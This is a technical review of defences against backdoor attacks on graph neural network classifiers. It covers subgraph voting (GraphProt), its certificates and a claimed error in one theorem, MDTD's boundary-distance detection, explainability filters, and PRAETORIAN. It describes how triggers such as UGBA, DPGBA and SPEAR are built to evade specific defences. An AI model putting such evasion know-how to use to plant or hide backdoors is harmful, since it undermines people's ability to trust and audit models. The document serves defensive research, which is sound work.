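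The experiments used sampling rates $p$ from 0 to 100%. Larger subgraphs raised both clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR), but accuracy rose faster, and 20% was chosen as a compromise. Varying the share of feature columns that GraphProt-TF keeps gave a similar trade-off, with the best balance at about 80%.

A defender with only black-box access couldn't repeat this tuning, which requires labelled clean graphs and working triggers, so they would have to rely on the default settings. That seems reasonable for GraphProt-R and GraphProt-T, since the same settings worked about as well on the other five datasets. GraphProt-TF's average ASR under GTA is 10.3% on AIDS and 18.2% on the rest, so the ablations make it look better than it usually is.

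### Why earlier tests of voting went worse

Two other teams had already tried voting defences against their own attacks, and neither was impressed.

Zhang and colleagues took a vote among the model's predictions for 100 copies of each graph. In each copy, they kept a random 10% of the node pairs and erased any edge between the two nodes of every other pair. Like Yang, Lai and colleagues, they found that extra votes soon stopped helping, in their case after about ten. On the Twitter dataset, when the trigger was 30% of the size of the average graph, the vote had almost no effect on the ASR, even with a model trained on thinned graphs.

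Five nodes are 32% of an average AIDS graph, so GraphProt can handle a trigger that is proportionally just as large. The difference is probably due to absolute size. On Twitter, 30% is about 19 nodes, which form 171 pairs. A copy that keeps 10% of the pairs still has about 17 of these, while a three-atom subgraph of an AIDS molecule has at most three pairs. GraphProt-R would face a similar problem on a 65-node graph with a 19-node trigger, because each subgraph would have 13 nodes, about four of them from the trigger.

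The GraphProt experiments don't test what happens when the trigger grows with the graph. COLLAB has the largest graphs of the six datasets, with about 74 nodes on average, while the others average a few dozen or fewer. But COLLAB's trigger also had five nodes, or 7% of the average graph. Good results on COLLAB show that GraphProt can find the signal in a fifth of a larger graph when the trigger stays small.

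Xi and colleagues tested a defence closer to GraphProt. It removed random nodes, set random features of the remaining nodes to zero, and took a majority vote. They tested it against the GTA attack on a GNN pre-trained on one chemical dataset and reused to predict toxicity on another. Removing more lowered the ASR but also reduced clean accuracy further, and they concluded that the defence might not be viable against GTA.

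Yang, Lai and colleagues used the same attack and usually lost less than six points of accuracy. Their filter might explain the difference, or toxicity might be harder to predict from a few atoms than the labels in their datasets. Running GraphProt on Xi and colleagues' toxicity data would help to decide between these explanations.

### Limits of the comparison

The baselines were designed for other situations. Downer, Wang and Wang built GNNSecurer to find poisoned graphs in training data, and Yang, Lai and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to defend against incoming queries. Fine-pruning was originally a defence for image models and needs access to the model's weights. The smoothing method came from work on small adversarial changes to graphs, not backdoors.

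GraphProt impressively matches defences that have access to much more information, using only the input graph and five queries. But the comparison omits its closest rivals, plain votes over thinned graphs like those that Zhang and colleagues and Xi and colleagues tried, which also need only queries. The only evidence of how much GraphProt's clustering improves on simple random sampling therefore comes from GraphProt-R, which still has the filter.

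The attacks were also not designed to resist a vote. GTA, SBA and Motif-Backdoor all train the model to respond to a whole trigger in a whole graph, not to fragments. Yang, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence leaves GraphProt's resilience to adaptive attackers uncertain, so they add a proof for GraphProt-R.

A short search in October 2026 found no independent replication of GraphProt and no 2025 or 2026 paper that uses it as a baseline. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) tests its new attack against three defences, Prune, OD and RIGBD. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* compares its method with those three and four others, including randomised smoothing. It reasonably leaves out GraphProt because it deals with node classification, where GraphProt doesn't apply. Until another team tests GraphProt on its own models, the evidence for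 it comes from one group's experiments.

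## What does a certificate for subgraph voting guarantee?

Yang, Lai and colleagues give a certificate, or proof, for GraphProt-R, the variant that samples nodes at random. It guarantees that no trigger up to a stated size can change the defended prediction for a given graph. The guarantee covers even triggers that nobody has invented yet, but only small ones. For a molecule of average size in the AIDS dataset, the five-node triggers used in the main tests are too large to be covered.

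### How far can a trigger move the vote?

Take a graph with $n$ nodes. For each vote, the defender draws $s$ nodes at random with replacement, so the same node can come up twice, and the model classifies the subgraph formed by the nodes drawn. Suppose an attacker changes the features of $r$ existing nodes and rewires the edges attached to them. One draw misses the altered nodes with probability $(n-r)/n$, so all $s$ draws miss them with probability

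$$u = \left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s$$

A subgraph without any altered nodes is identical to the one the defender would have drawn from the clean graph, so the model gives it the same label. Only the remaining share, $1-u$, can change. In the worst case, all of those subgraphs used to vote for the leading class A and now vote for the runner-up B. Class A then loses $1-u$ and class B gains $1-u$, so the gap between them shrinks by $2(1-u)$. Class A therefore stays ahead whenever

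$$p_A - p_B > 2(1-u)$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that a random subgraph of the clean graph gets class A, and $p_B$ is an upper bound for class B. Yang, Lai and colleagues also subtract two rounding terms from the gap. Each is smaller than $1/n^s$, which is 0.00024 for three draws from 16 atoms.

For the 16-atom molecule and three-atom samples used earlier, the condition gives:

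| Altered atoms | Subgraphs that miss them all | Gap required | Votes for class A required, with two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.35 | 68% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.66 | 83% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.93 | 96% |
| 4 | 42% | 1.16 | impossible |
| 5 | 32% | 1.35 | impossible |

The gap can't exceed 1, so no vote on this molecule, however one-sided, can be certified against four altered atoms. By then the trigger reaches more than half of the subgraphs and could outvote all the others. (If the defender draws three different atoms each time, as in the earlier example, the required gaps for one to three altered atoms rise slightly, to 0.38, 0.70 and 0.98.)

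A larger graph doesn't help if the defender still samples 20% of its nodes, because the number of draws grows with the graph. With five altered nodes, $u$ approaches 37% as the graph grows and never reaches 50%. To raise $u$ above 50%, the defender would have to sample a smaller fraction. On a graph of 74 nodes, the COLLAB average, the defender can make at most nine draws per subgraph if more than half of the subgraphs are to be free of a five-node trigger, while the 20% rule gives 14.

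### A certified answer can still be wrong

The certificate holds for a backdoored model because it does not depend on how the model was trained. It requires only that the model always give the same answer for the same subgraph. Even if an attacker chose the weights and the trigger together, with full knowledge of the defence, subgraphs that contain no part of the trigger keep the labels they had before.

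For the same reason, the certificate can't show that the answer is correct. If a model labels every three-atom subgraph "benign", all the votes agree, so the gap is 1. The defender can then certify "benign" against any change to three atoms, even for a poisonous molecule. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test graphs that the vote both classifies correctly and certifies. Measuring it requires labelled graphs, which a defender with only black-box access may not have.

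Certified accuracy is normally measured on clean graphs, but a defender receives a graph that may already contain a trigger. For altered nodes, the bound holds whether one starts from the clean graph or the triggered one. If the votes on a submitted 16-atom molecule have a gap above 0.66, no change to two atoms can alter the label. Undoing a two-atom trigger is such a change, so the defender knows that the original molecule would have received the same label.

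### The wrong constant in Theorem 2

Yang, Lai and colleagues state the condition for altered nodes as their Theorem 2. In the accepted preprint it reads

$$2\left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^s > 1 - (p_A - p_B - \delta_A - \delta_B)$$

where $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ are the rounding terms. The derivation above gives the same inequality with a 2 where the preprint has the 1 on the right-hand side.

The 2 is correct. If a vote is unanimous, the right-hand side of the printed formula is zero, so the condition holds for any trigger that leaves at least one node unchanged. It would certify the 16-atom molecule against an attacker who changes 15 atoms. For a five-atom trigger, the printed formula requires a gap of only 0.35, but about 68% of the subgraphs contain at least one of those five atoms. If one atom is enough to activate the backdoor, the target class gets about 68% of the votes, even if every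 subgraph voted for the true class before the attack.

The preprint's own Theorem 1, which covers triggers that add nodes, points the same way. Its condition is

$$\max_{n_\Delta \le n+r}\left[\left(\frac{n_\Delta}{n}\right)^s - 2\left(\frac{n_\Delta - r}{n}\right)^s\right] + 1 - (p_A - p_B - \delta_A - \delta_B) < 0$$

where $n_\Delta$ is the number of nodes after the attack. If the attack adds no nodes, $n_\Delta = n$, the first term equals 1, and together with the other 1 it makes 2. The authors probably lost that first term when they simplified the formula.

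*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) has an older proof of the same form. It covers bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the training data and lets them vote. Bagging samples training examples, while GraphProt samples nodes. The paper's result for modified examples also has the factor of 2, and anyone who implements GraphProt's certificate should include that factor too.

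Jia and colleagues' experiments on images also help explain why small graphs are so hard to certify. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they certified 91.1% of test images against 100 altered training examples, using samples of 100 examples. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so only about 15% of such samples contain any altered ones. One altered atom in a 16-atom molecule already affects a slightly larger share of the sampled subgraphs.

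### Injected nodes and the filter

An attacker may add new nodes and leave the existing ones alone. The submitted graph then has $n+r$ nodes, and a sample misses the new ones with probability $(n/(n+r))^s$. Samples that miss them have the same distribution as samples from the original graph. Working through the worst case as before gives the condition

$$p_A - p_B > \left(\frac{n+r}{n}\right)^s - 1$$

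For the 16-atom molecule, the required gaps for one to four injected atoms are 0.20, 0.42, 0.67 and 0.95. A fifth would require 1.26. These values match Theorem 1 with $n_\Delta = n + r$. The maximum in the printed theorem has no lower limit on $n_\Delta$, which taken literally would rule out every certificate. Presumably, the maximum should cover only graphs that have gained nodes.

GraphProt-R doesn't quite meet the theorem's assumptions here. The proof keeps $s$ fixed, but GraphProt-R sets it to 20% of the number of nodes, rounded down, so four injected atoms raise $s$ from 3 to 4. A defender could avoid this by using the same $s$ for every graph. If degree is a feature, the defender also has to recalculate it inside each subgraph, because attaching a new node to an old one changes the old node's degree.

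The clustering filter creates a more serious gap. Yang, Lai and colleagues state both theorems for subgraphs drawn from the original graph $G$, but GraphProt draws them from the filtered graph $G'$. The filter uses the whole graph to decide what to remove, so a trigger can affect which genuine atoms remain. Suppose the filter removes nothing from a clean molecule, but adding a two-atom trigger shifts the clusters so that the filter deletes four genuine atoms. A subgraph that misses the trigger is then drawn from a different set of atoms than in the clean molecule, so the proof's central step fails.

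A bound on how far the trigger can shift the clusters would fix this, but neither theorem contains one. The damage could be severe, because each smaller group can contain almost half of the nodes. Real clusterings are probably more stable, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

The defender can easily restore the proof by leaving out the filter, or by sampling first and then filtering each subgraph separately. The second option works because the filter and the model together act as one fixed function of the subgraph, which is all the proof requires. But clustering three atoms is pointless, so this option would make sense only on large graphs. GraphProt's low attack success rates come from filtering before sampling, which the proof doesn't cover.

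### Certified accuracy, and what it costs in queries

Yang, Lai and colleagues measured certified accuracy for GraphProt-R on two molecule datasets, using GCN models backdoored with GTA. They drew 1,000 subgraphs per graph and tried several sampling rates. Certified accuracy was highest at a rate of about 20%, reaching 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1. For the other 64% of AIDS graphs, the vote was wrong or the gap was too small to certify.

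The paper doesn't state in the text which trigger size these figures refer to, which makes them hard to interpret, since certified accuracy always falls as the trigger grows. It uses the condition for injected nodes, which can't cover more than four on a 16-atom molecule. It also reports that certified accuracy falls towards zero as the sampling rate approaches 60%. At that rate each subgraph has nine atoms, and certifying against one injected atom would still need a gap of only 0.73, which many graphs should reach, while certifying against two would be impossible. The figures therefore probably refer to triggers of two to four nodes, although AIDS graphs vary in size and this is only a rough inference.

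In the same experiment, "defense data accuracy" on poisoned graphs was 56.4% for AIDS and 40.3% for NCI1. The paper describes this as accuracy on poisoned data that satisfies Theorem 2. If the experiment's code uses the printed constant, it counted some graphs that shouldn't qualify. This error doesn't affect the 36.0% and 24.1% figures, which depend on Theorem 1, but the problem with the filter does affect them if the 1,000 subgraphs came from filtered graphs.

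GraphProt's main tests used five votes, which is too few to certify anything. The defender has to estimate $p_A$ from the votes, allowing for chance. Zhang and colleagues used 99.9% confidence for an earlier certificate. At that level, if all $K$ votes agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/K}$. For five votes the bound is 25%, which doesn't establish that class A is the most likely class. With two classes, certifying the prediction for the 16-atom molecule against one altered atom takes at least 18 unanimous votes. Two altered atoms take at least 38, and three take at least 187. If some votes disagree, more are needed.

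The certificate also applies to the most probable class, which a small vote can miss. Suppose the true class has a 68% chance on each subgraph of the clean molecule, just enough for the certificate to cover one altered atom. A five-vote majority is then wrong about 19% of the time, even without an attack. The worst one-atom trigger lowers the true class's chance on each subgraph to barely more than 50%, so a five-vote majority is right only slightly more than half the time. A defender who wants the guarantee needs hundreds of queries per graph, far more than the handful that made GraphProt attractive.

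### Sampling edges

The earlier certificate belongs to Zhang and colleagues' vote over thinned graphs. A graph with $n$ nodes has $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, and each thinned copy keeps a random $z$ of them. If the trigger alters $R$ pairs, the chance that a vote misses all of them is $\binom{N-R}{z}/\binom{N}{z}$. Zhang and colleagues certify the answer when

$$\binom{N-R}{z} > (1.5 - p_A)\binom{N}{z}$$

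This is the same worst-case argument, with $1-p_A$ as the upper bound on the runner-up. For two classes, it also confirms the factor of 2 in GraphProt's formula.

A trigger of $t$ nodes can alter up to $t(t-1)/2$ pairs. When each vote keeps 10% of the pairs, about 53% of the votes miss a four-node trigger, which has six pairs, but only 35% miss a five-node trigger, which has ten. The certificate requires more than half the votes to miss the trigger, so four nodes is the limit even when the vote is unanimous. In Zhang and colleagues' Twitter experiment, every certified trigger size was below 10% of the average graph's 63 nodes, while their default trigger had 13. Their vote still weakened the 13-node trigger considerably when the model had trained on thinned graphs. A defence can work against triggers much larger than it can certify, because real backdoors aren't usually activated by every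 fragment of the trigger.

In *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks*, Kato, Meguro and colleagues criticise existing certified defences for adding uniform noise. Random pair sampling is uniform in this sense because it is as likely to erase an important edge as an irrelevant one.

Sampling nodes could give a much stronger certificate against triggers that change only edges. A subgraph with just one node of an SBA trigger contains none of the altered edges, so it still gets its original label. For a 16-atom molecule, 81% of three-atom samples contain at most one atom of a five-atom trigger, which lowers the required gap from 1.35 to 0.38. For a 74-node graph with 14 draws, the gap falls from 1.25 to 0.41.

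This version follows from the same argument, though Yang, Lai and colleagues don't include it. It would suit datasets like COLLAB, where the only features are degrees, because an attacker has no separate features to change if the defender recalculates the degrees in each subgraph. It would give no protection against GTA on molecules whose atoms have their own features.

### Counting votes exactly

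With random sampling, the defender needs many votes and can only give a guarantee with some level of confidence. Dividing the graph with a hash function avoids both problems. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) likewise replaces random sampling with a hash function, to limit how many models each poisoned training example can influence, and reports that this made the vote more robust with almost no downside.

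According to *AGNNCert* (2025), GNNCert hashes the submitted graph's edges into $T_e$ groups and its nodes' features into $T_n$ groups, then takes a vote over the resulting subgraphs. If only edges can change and each edge belongs to a single subgraph, $m$ altered edges can change at most $m$ votes. Each changed vote reduces the winning class's lead by at most two, so the answer cannot change if the lead is larger than $2m$.

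If 30 subgraphs vote 26 to 4, for instance, a five-node trigger cannot change the answer. It can alter at most ten edges and so switch at most ten votes, which would still leave a result of 16 to 14. The defender can certify the answer with exactly 30 queries and no sampling error. With pair sampling at 10%, no number of votes would be enough to certify the answer against a trigger of this size.

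On small graphs, this division leaves each subgraph with few or no edges. A chain of 16 atoms has 15 bonds, so if the defender divides them among 30 subgraphs, at least half of the subgraphs have no bonds. If the atoms' features are the same in every subgraph, the subgraphs without bonds are identical and all get the same label. The lead may then be large and the certificate valid even though the model has mostly classified unconnected atoms. A COLLAB graph of average size and density has about 1,360 edges, or about 45 per subgraph, so the model has more structure to classify.

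*AGNNCert* lists three limits of GNNCert:

- Its guarantee covers changes to edges or to features. It covers both together only when $T_e$ and $T_n$ are equal, and the certified number of changes is then smaller by a factor of $T$, their common value.
- It works only for graph classification.
- It doesn't cover injected nodes.

The last limit follows from how GNNCert divides the edges. A new node can bring any number of edges, and the hash function may spread them across every subgraph, so one injected node can affect every vote. One remedy is to assign each edge according to the node that sends the message along it, which keeps all of a new node's messages to its neighbours in the same subgraph. AGNNCert, a later voting method, is meant to cover arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and features, also with a deterministic guarantee.

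PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks* (2025), covers the same kinds of change but in the training graphs. Its supplementary proof counts votes across a set of classifiers, each with its own weights, and compares the votes before and after poisoning. Someone who has received one finished model therefore can't use PGNNCert, because it requires training the whole set.

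### Which certificates work on a finished model?

GraphProt-R, Zhang and colleagues' pair sampling and GNNCert can all use an already trained model, even a backdoored one, because their proofs concern changes to the query. *Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* analyzes a similar vote but assumes that the vote classifies the clean graph correctly, which a defender can't take for granted.

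These proofs hold without special training, but the vote may need such training to be usefully accurate, as Zhang and colleagues' vote did on Twitter graphs. A model trained only on whole graphs could also lose accuracy on GNNCert's sparse subgraphs. GraphProt-R loses less accuracy on molecules, but the certificate requires a large majority of subgraphs to agree, which is harder to reach than the bare majority needed for a correct prediction. A buyer who can't retrain the model should measure the vote's accuracy on a few labelled graphs before paying for the extra queries.

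## Can an input that carries a trigger be recognised when it arrives?

A voting defence makes extra queries for every graph, although most graphs carry no trigger. A filter holds back only the suspicious graphs, and the model classifies the rest as usual. In published tests, filters for graph classifiers catch most triggers, but they need the model's weights, and some also hold back many clean graphs. For node classifiers, the two strongest recent methods need the training graph and produce a new model.

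### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's predicted class changes. An input's distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that gives it a different class:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \big\{ \|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \big\}$$

Suppose a model takes a single number as input and labels it "toxic" if it is above 5. An input of 5.2 is 0.2 from the boundary, and an input of 9 is 4 away. Real inputs contain many numbers, and $\|\delta\|$ measures the overall size of the change to them.

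In *MDTD* (2023), Rajabi, Niu and colleagues claim that triggered inputs usually lie farther from the decision boundary than clean ones. Backdoored models tend to classify triggered inputs with unusual confidence, and overturning a confident prediction usually takes a larger change to the input.

Their direct evidence for this comes from images. They added random noise to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each trigger and estimated how much noise each image could take before its predicted label changed. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.015 for clean images and between 0.308 and 0.893 for the six kinds of trigger. For graphs, they plotted the values in the model's second-to-last layer. Clean and triggered graphs formed clearly separate groups, which fits the claim but doesn't measure their distance from the decision boundary.

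### How MDTD measures distance on a graph

MDTD stands for multi-domain Trojan detector ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). It first estimates how far the input is from the boundary, using existing methods for fooling models with small changes.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each input number would make the current class less likely, then moves each number by the same amount in that direction. The iterative version, IFGSM, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The size of the change that flips the label is used as an estimate of the smallest change that would flip it. Because the change found does flip the label, the estimate can be too high but never too low.

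For a graph with $n$ nodes and $d$ features per node, MDTD looks for an $n \times d$ table of changes $\delta$ such that

$$h(G, X+\delta) \neq h(G, X)$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $X$ holds the node features and $G$ holds the edges. Only the features change. A molecule of 16 atoms with ten features each gives the search 160 numbers to adjust. The result needn't be a possible molecule, since an atom may end up as 0.7 carbon and 0.2 oxygen, but the model will still assign it a class.

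The graph version of MDTD is not a black-box method, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A company can therefore use it on a model file it has downloaded, but not on a model it only rents access to. For images, Rajabi and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the model's outputs and uses HopSkipJump to work out a direction from many queries. They describe adapting this to graphs as an open problem. The one black-box graph attack they found adds and removes nodes and edges, which doesn't fit MDTD's use of a distance measured in features.

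### Setting the threshold

The second stage uses clean samples to decide which distances are suspicious. The defender measures the distance for each clean sample, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and flags a new input if

$$|d - \mu| > \alpha\sigma, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{2}\,\text{erfc}^{-1}(\gamma)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of clean inputs the defender is willing to flag by mistake, and $\text{erfc}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the complementary error function, which describes the tails of a bell curve. For $\gamma = 15\%$, the value used on graphs, $\alpha$ is about 1.44. The formula assumes that clean distances follow a bell curve.

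This rule also flags inputs that are unusually close to the boundary, even though the claim behind MDTD gives no reason to suspect them. A one-sided rule with the same 15% allowance could set the threshold at 1.04 standard deviations above the mean and would catch more triggers.

With 30 clean samples or fewer, Rajabi and colleagues switch to $\alpha = T\mu/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $T$ comes from the t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. This looks like a mistake. The $\sqrt{N}$ belongs in a formula for the uncertainty of an average, but the defender wants to know where a single new graph could fall. With 25 clean graphs and a mean distance $\mu$ of twice the standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula would flag about 55% of clean graphs instead of 15%. The usual formula for a single new observation, $\alpha = T\sqrt{1+1/N}$,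 gives a more sensible $\alpha$ of 1.52. The graph experiments used 100 to 500 clean samples, so the problem doesn't affect their results.

### Results on four graph datasets

Rajabi and colleagues tested MDTD on graph classifiers that they had backdoored with GTA. They used the datasets AIDS, COLLAB, WinMal (1,361 Windows programs represented as graphs of their function calls) and Toxicant (10,000 compounds labelled toxic or non-toxic).

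| Dataset | FGSM: triggers caught | FGSM: false alarms | IFGSM: triggers caught | IFGSM: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 84.1% | 14.5% | 96.3% | 12.9% |
| WinMal | 96.0% | 10.5% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Toxicant | 25.1% | 16.2% | 100% | 12.8% |
| COLLAB | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With IFGSM, MDTD misses almost no triggers, but its performance depends heavily on the quality of the estimate. In the Toxicant row, MDTD finds every trigger with IFGSM, but with FGSM, which takes a single step, it does only slightly better than flagging graphs at random.

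The false-alarm rates are uncertain. The two WinMal rates equal 4/38 and 3/38, so the test may have included as few as 38 clean graphs. On COLLAB, a rule designed to flag 15% of clean graphs flagged none, so the distances for clean graphs there probably aren't normally distributed.

In ordinary use, most alarms would be false. Suppose 1,000 molecules arrive and ten of them carry a trigger. At the rates for IFGSM on the AIDS dataset, MDTD would catch nine or ten of the triggers but also flag about 128 clean molecules, so only about 7% of the flagged molecules would have one. A drug company could perhaps check 137 molecules by hand, but a fraud-detection service with a million queries a day couldn't check everything it flagged.

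These tests also cover only one attack, GTA, which changes the node features that MDTD uses to measure distance. Rajabi and colleagues didn't test MDTD on graphs against SBA, which changes only edges, and they ran no competing detector on the graph datasets. They did test MDTD on the AIDS dataset against an attacker who knows about the defence, and a later section covers such attackers.

### When a clean input is also far from the boundary

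Even if every triggered input is far from the boundary, a distant input may still be clean. This causes problems in some of Rajabi and colleagues' image results. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, clean images tolerated an average of 0.308 units of noise, while images with one nearly invisible trigger tolerated only 0.239. They score detectors from 0 to 1 using the harmonic mean of the share of triggers caught and the share of clean inputs let through. For this trigger, MDTD scored 0.74 with IFGSM and 0.12 with HopSkipJump.

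MDTD also failed on a set of flower photographs with a white square as the trigger, where the IFGSM version scored 0.08. Rajabi and colleagues attribute this to white flowers among the clean images, which look somewhat like the trigger. This seems plausible for the white square, but it explains less well why the HopSkipJump version scored 0.03 on the same photographs with a nearly invisible trigger.

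They report no comparable failure on graphs, but one is easy to construct. Suppose 80% of clean molecules are "benign", with an average distance of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and 20% are "toxic", with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Pooling them gives a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so MDTD flags anything beyond about 2.66. It flags 15% of clean molecules, as intended, but nearly all of these are toxic, and they make up about 75% of the toxic class. A toxic compound that a trigger moves into the benign class at a distance of 2.5 is not flagged, even though ordinary benign molecules have much smaller distances.

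Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class would catch the trigger in this example, because the threshold for "benign" would fall to about 1.43. But the defender would need enough clean graphs in every class, which may be difficult with only a few dozen in total.

### Scoring how much a prediction depends on a few edges

An older filter for graph classifiers looks for the trigger itself. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022), Jiang and Li assume that a trigger influences the prediction far more than any ordinary part of the graph does. They use an explainer, which scores each edge's contribution to the prediction, and mark the highest-scoring edges as suspects.

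The number of edges marked as suspect depends on how unevenly the explainer spreads its scores. Jiang and Li divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and leave that share of the edges unmarked. In a graph with 50 edges, a ratio of 0.8 would mark ten. If a few edges stand out, the ratio is high and few are marked. A large trigger spreads its influence over many edges, which lowers the ratio, so more are marked.

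The filter then computes two drops in the probability of the predicted class $y$. Fidelity is the drop after deleting the suspect edges, and infidelity is the drop after keeping only those edges. Jiang and Li subtract one from the other to get an explainability score. If $G^m$ contains only the suspect edges and $G^{1-m}$ contains only the others, the original graph's probability cancels out:

$$\text{ES} = \big[f(G)_y - f(G^{1-m})_y\big] - \big[f(G)_y - f(G^m)_y\big] = f(G^m)_y - f(G^{1-m})_y$$

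The score therefore compares how strongly the suspect edges and the remaining edges support the prediction. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.95 from the trigger alone and 0.10 from the rest of the molecule, the score is 0.85. In a clean molecule, the two probabilities might be 0.70 and 0.60, for a score of 0.10.

The threshold is the highest score among a small set of clean graphs. If a new clean graph resembles those $N$ graphs, its chance of scoring above all of them is only $1/(N+1)$, or about 2% for 50 graphs. That is far below MDTD's 15% allowance, but a single unusual graph in the clean set can raise the threshold and let triggers through. When a graph reaches the threshold, the defender deletes its suspect edges and queries the model again, so the user still gets an answer.

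Jiang and Li tested the filter on AIDS, Bitcoin and MUTAG, a set of molecules, with settings that match the defaults of the random-subgraph attack SBA. On MUTAG, the filter reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 77% to 5%. On AIDS, it reduced clean accuracy by four points. Jiang and Li don't compare these ASRs with that of a clean model, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 5% comes from the backdoor.

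Most of the triggers that the filter missed were in sparse graphs. When a graph has few edges, each one matters to the prediction, so the trigger's edges don't stand out. Deleting edges leaves the node features in place, so it might not disable a GTA trigger.

This filter may fail on a clean graph whose class depends on one small part. If a molecule is poisonous because of a single group of atoms, the edges in that group may get a very high score. The filter would then delete the evidence of toxicity and could report the molecule as benign. In a safety screen, it would be much better to have a person check such a molecule than to correct it automatically.

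Jiang and Li's explainer, integrated gradients, computes gradients at many points between a blank input and the real one. This normally requires the model's weights, although they describe the explainer as using only the model's inputs and outputs. So the filter works on a finished model, but it isn't a black-box method either.

### Filtering the neighbours of a node

In node classification, the defender can use two simple methods to try to cut off the trigger's nodes and keep the rest of the neighbourhood.

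Edge removal compares the features of the two nodes on each edge and deletes the edge if their similarity is too low. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This method needs only the submitted graph, without the model's weights or extra queries.

In outlier detection, the defender trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's data and then reconstructs it. The defender then removes the nodes that the autoencoder reconstructs least accurately. This requires a graph on which to train the autoencoder, but not the classifier's weights.

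Attackers have designed triggers to evade each method. UGBA gives its trigger nodes features similar to those of the node they attach to, which defeats edge removal. DPGBA trains its trigger nodes to look like ordinary nodes in the graph, which is meant to defeat outlier detection.

Both defences can run on a finished model, as Yang, Tang and colleagues point out in their paper on PRAETORIAN, but they applied them only during training. Their results are therefore indirect evidence of how well the methods would work as filters. Two other groups have also tested edge removal against the same attacks, in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, and in *DMGNN* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). These are the ASRs that remained on the citation network Cora:

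| Defence and source | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge removal, Yang, Tang and colleagues | 58.4% | 94.3% | 91.7% |
| Edge removal, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 20.6% | 97.3% | 20.8% |
| Edge removal, Sui and colleagues | 24.5% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Outlier detection, Yang, Tang and colleagues | 98.5% | 57.4% | 94.2% |
| Outlier detection, *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 59.6% | 0.0% | 94.1% |

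All three groups found that edge removal fails against UGBA, and both groups that tested outlier detection found that it fails against DPGBA. The other results vary so much that the settings must matter a great deal. On the larger citation network OGB-arxiv, Yang, Tang and colleagues found that DPGBA still had an ASR of 90.9% after edge removal, while *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports 0.2%. Both groups poisoned 565 nodes, but they may have used different similarity thresholds.

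Removing too much can also make the classifier much less accurate. When Yang, Tang and colleagues tested both methods against GTA on OGB-arxiv, the ASR fell to zero, but clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to about 39%.

Neither method helps much against a trigger in the target node's own features. SPEAR, an attack that uses such a trigger, kept an attack success rate above 99% on Cora against both methods.

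Sui and colleagues' own method, DMGNN, looks for small subgraphs whose presence changes a node's predicted class and deletes them from the poisoned data. The highest attack success rate after this defence was 2.5%, but the method needs the training data.

### PRAETORIAN

PRAETORIAN also needs the poisoned training graph. Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that a trigger must strongly influence the node it attacks, either through a few powerful nodes or through many weaker ones acting together. They give every node two scores to cover both cases.

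The external-influence score measures how much masking a node's features changes its neighbours' predicted probabilities. The internal-correlation score comes from an autoencoder that rebuilds a node's hidden features from its surroundings. An attacker plants similar triggers many times in the training graph, so the autoencoder can memorise them. PRAETORIAN therefore treats nodes that are unusually easy to rebuild as suspicious, which is the opposite of outlier detection.

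PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the edges to the labelled training nodes. It sorts those nodes by score and looks for a large gap near the top of the list. It infers the target class from the nodes above the gap and searches their neighbourhoods for trigger nodes. On average, 98.6% of the nodes it flagged were trigger nodes, and it found 91.2% of all trigger nodes.

Deleting the detected nodes and training normally still left an average ASR of 66%, even though detection had found nearly all the poisoned nodes. PRAETORIAN reaches its average ASR of 0.55% only by also training the new classifier not to assign the detected nodes to the target class.

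A defender with a finished model could still reuse the external-influence score by masking each neighbour of a submitted node in turn and measuring how much the model's scores change. But this signal is weak by itself. When Yang, Tang and colleagues removed the internal-correlation score from PRAETORIAN, the ASR on OGB-arxiv was 99.1% for UGBA and 92.7% for DPGBA. DPGBA's trigger nodes are all connected to one another, so the others still work when one is masked. The internal-correlation score is harder to reuse because an autoencoder has nothing to memorise from a single submitted trigger.

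### The feature-homophily defence

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* presents CoGBD, which covers triggers in node features as well as added subgraphs. It uses feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{feat}}(v) = \text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big)$$

where $\text{sim}$ is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity and $\text{AGGR}$ combines the neighbours' features. The idea is that a trigger makes a node fit its surroundings less well. On OGB-arxiv, clean nodes had an average homophily of about 0.81 in the SPEAR test, while nodes that SPEAR had poisoned averaged 0.09. GTA's trigger nodes averaged −0.10.

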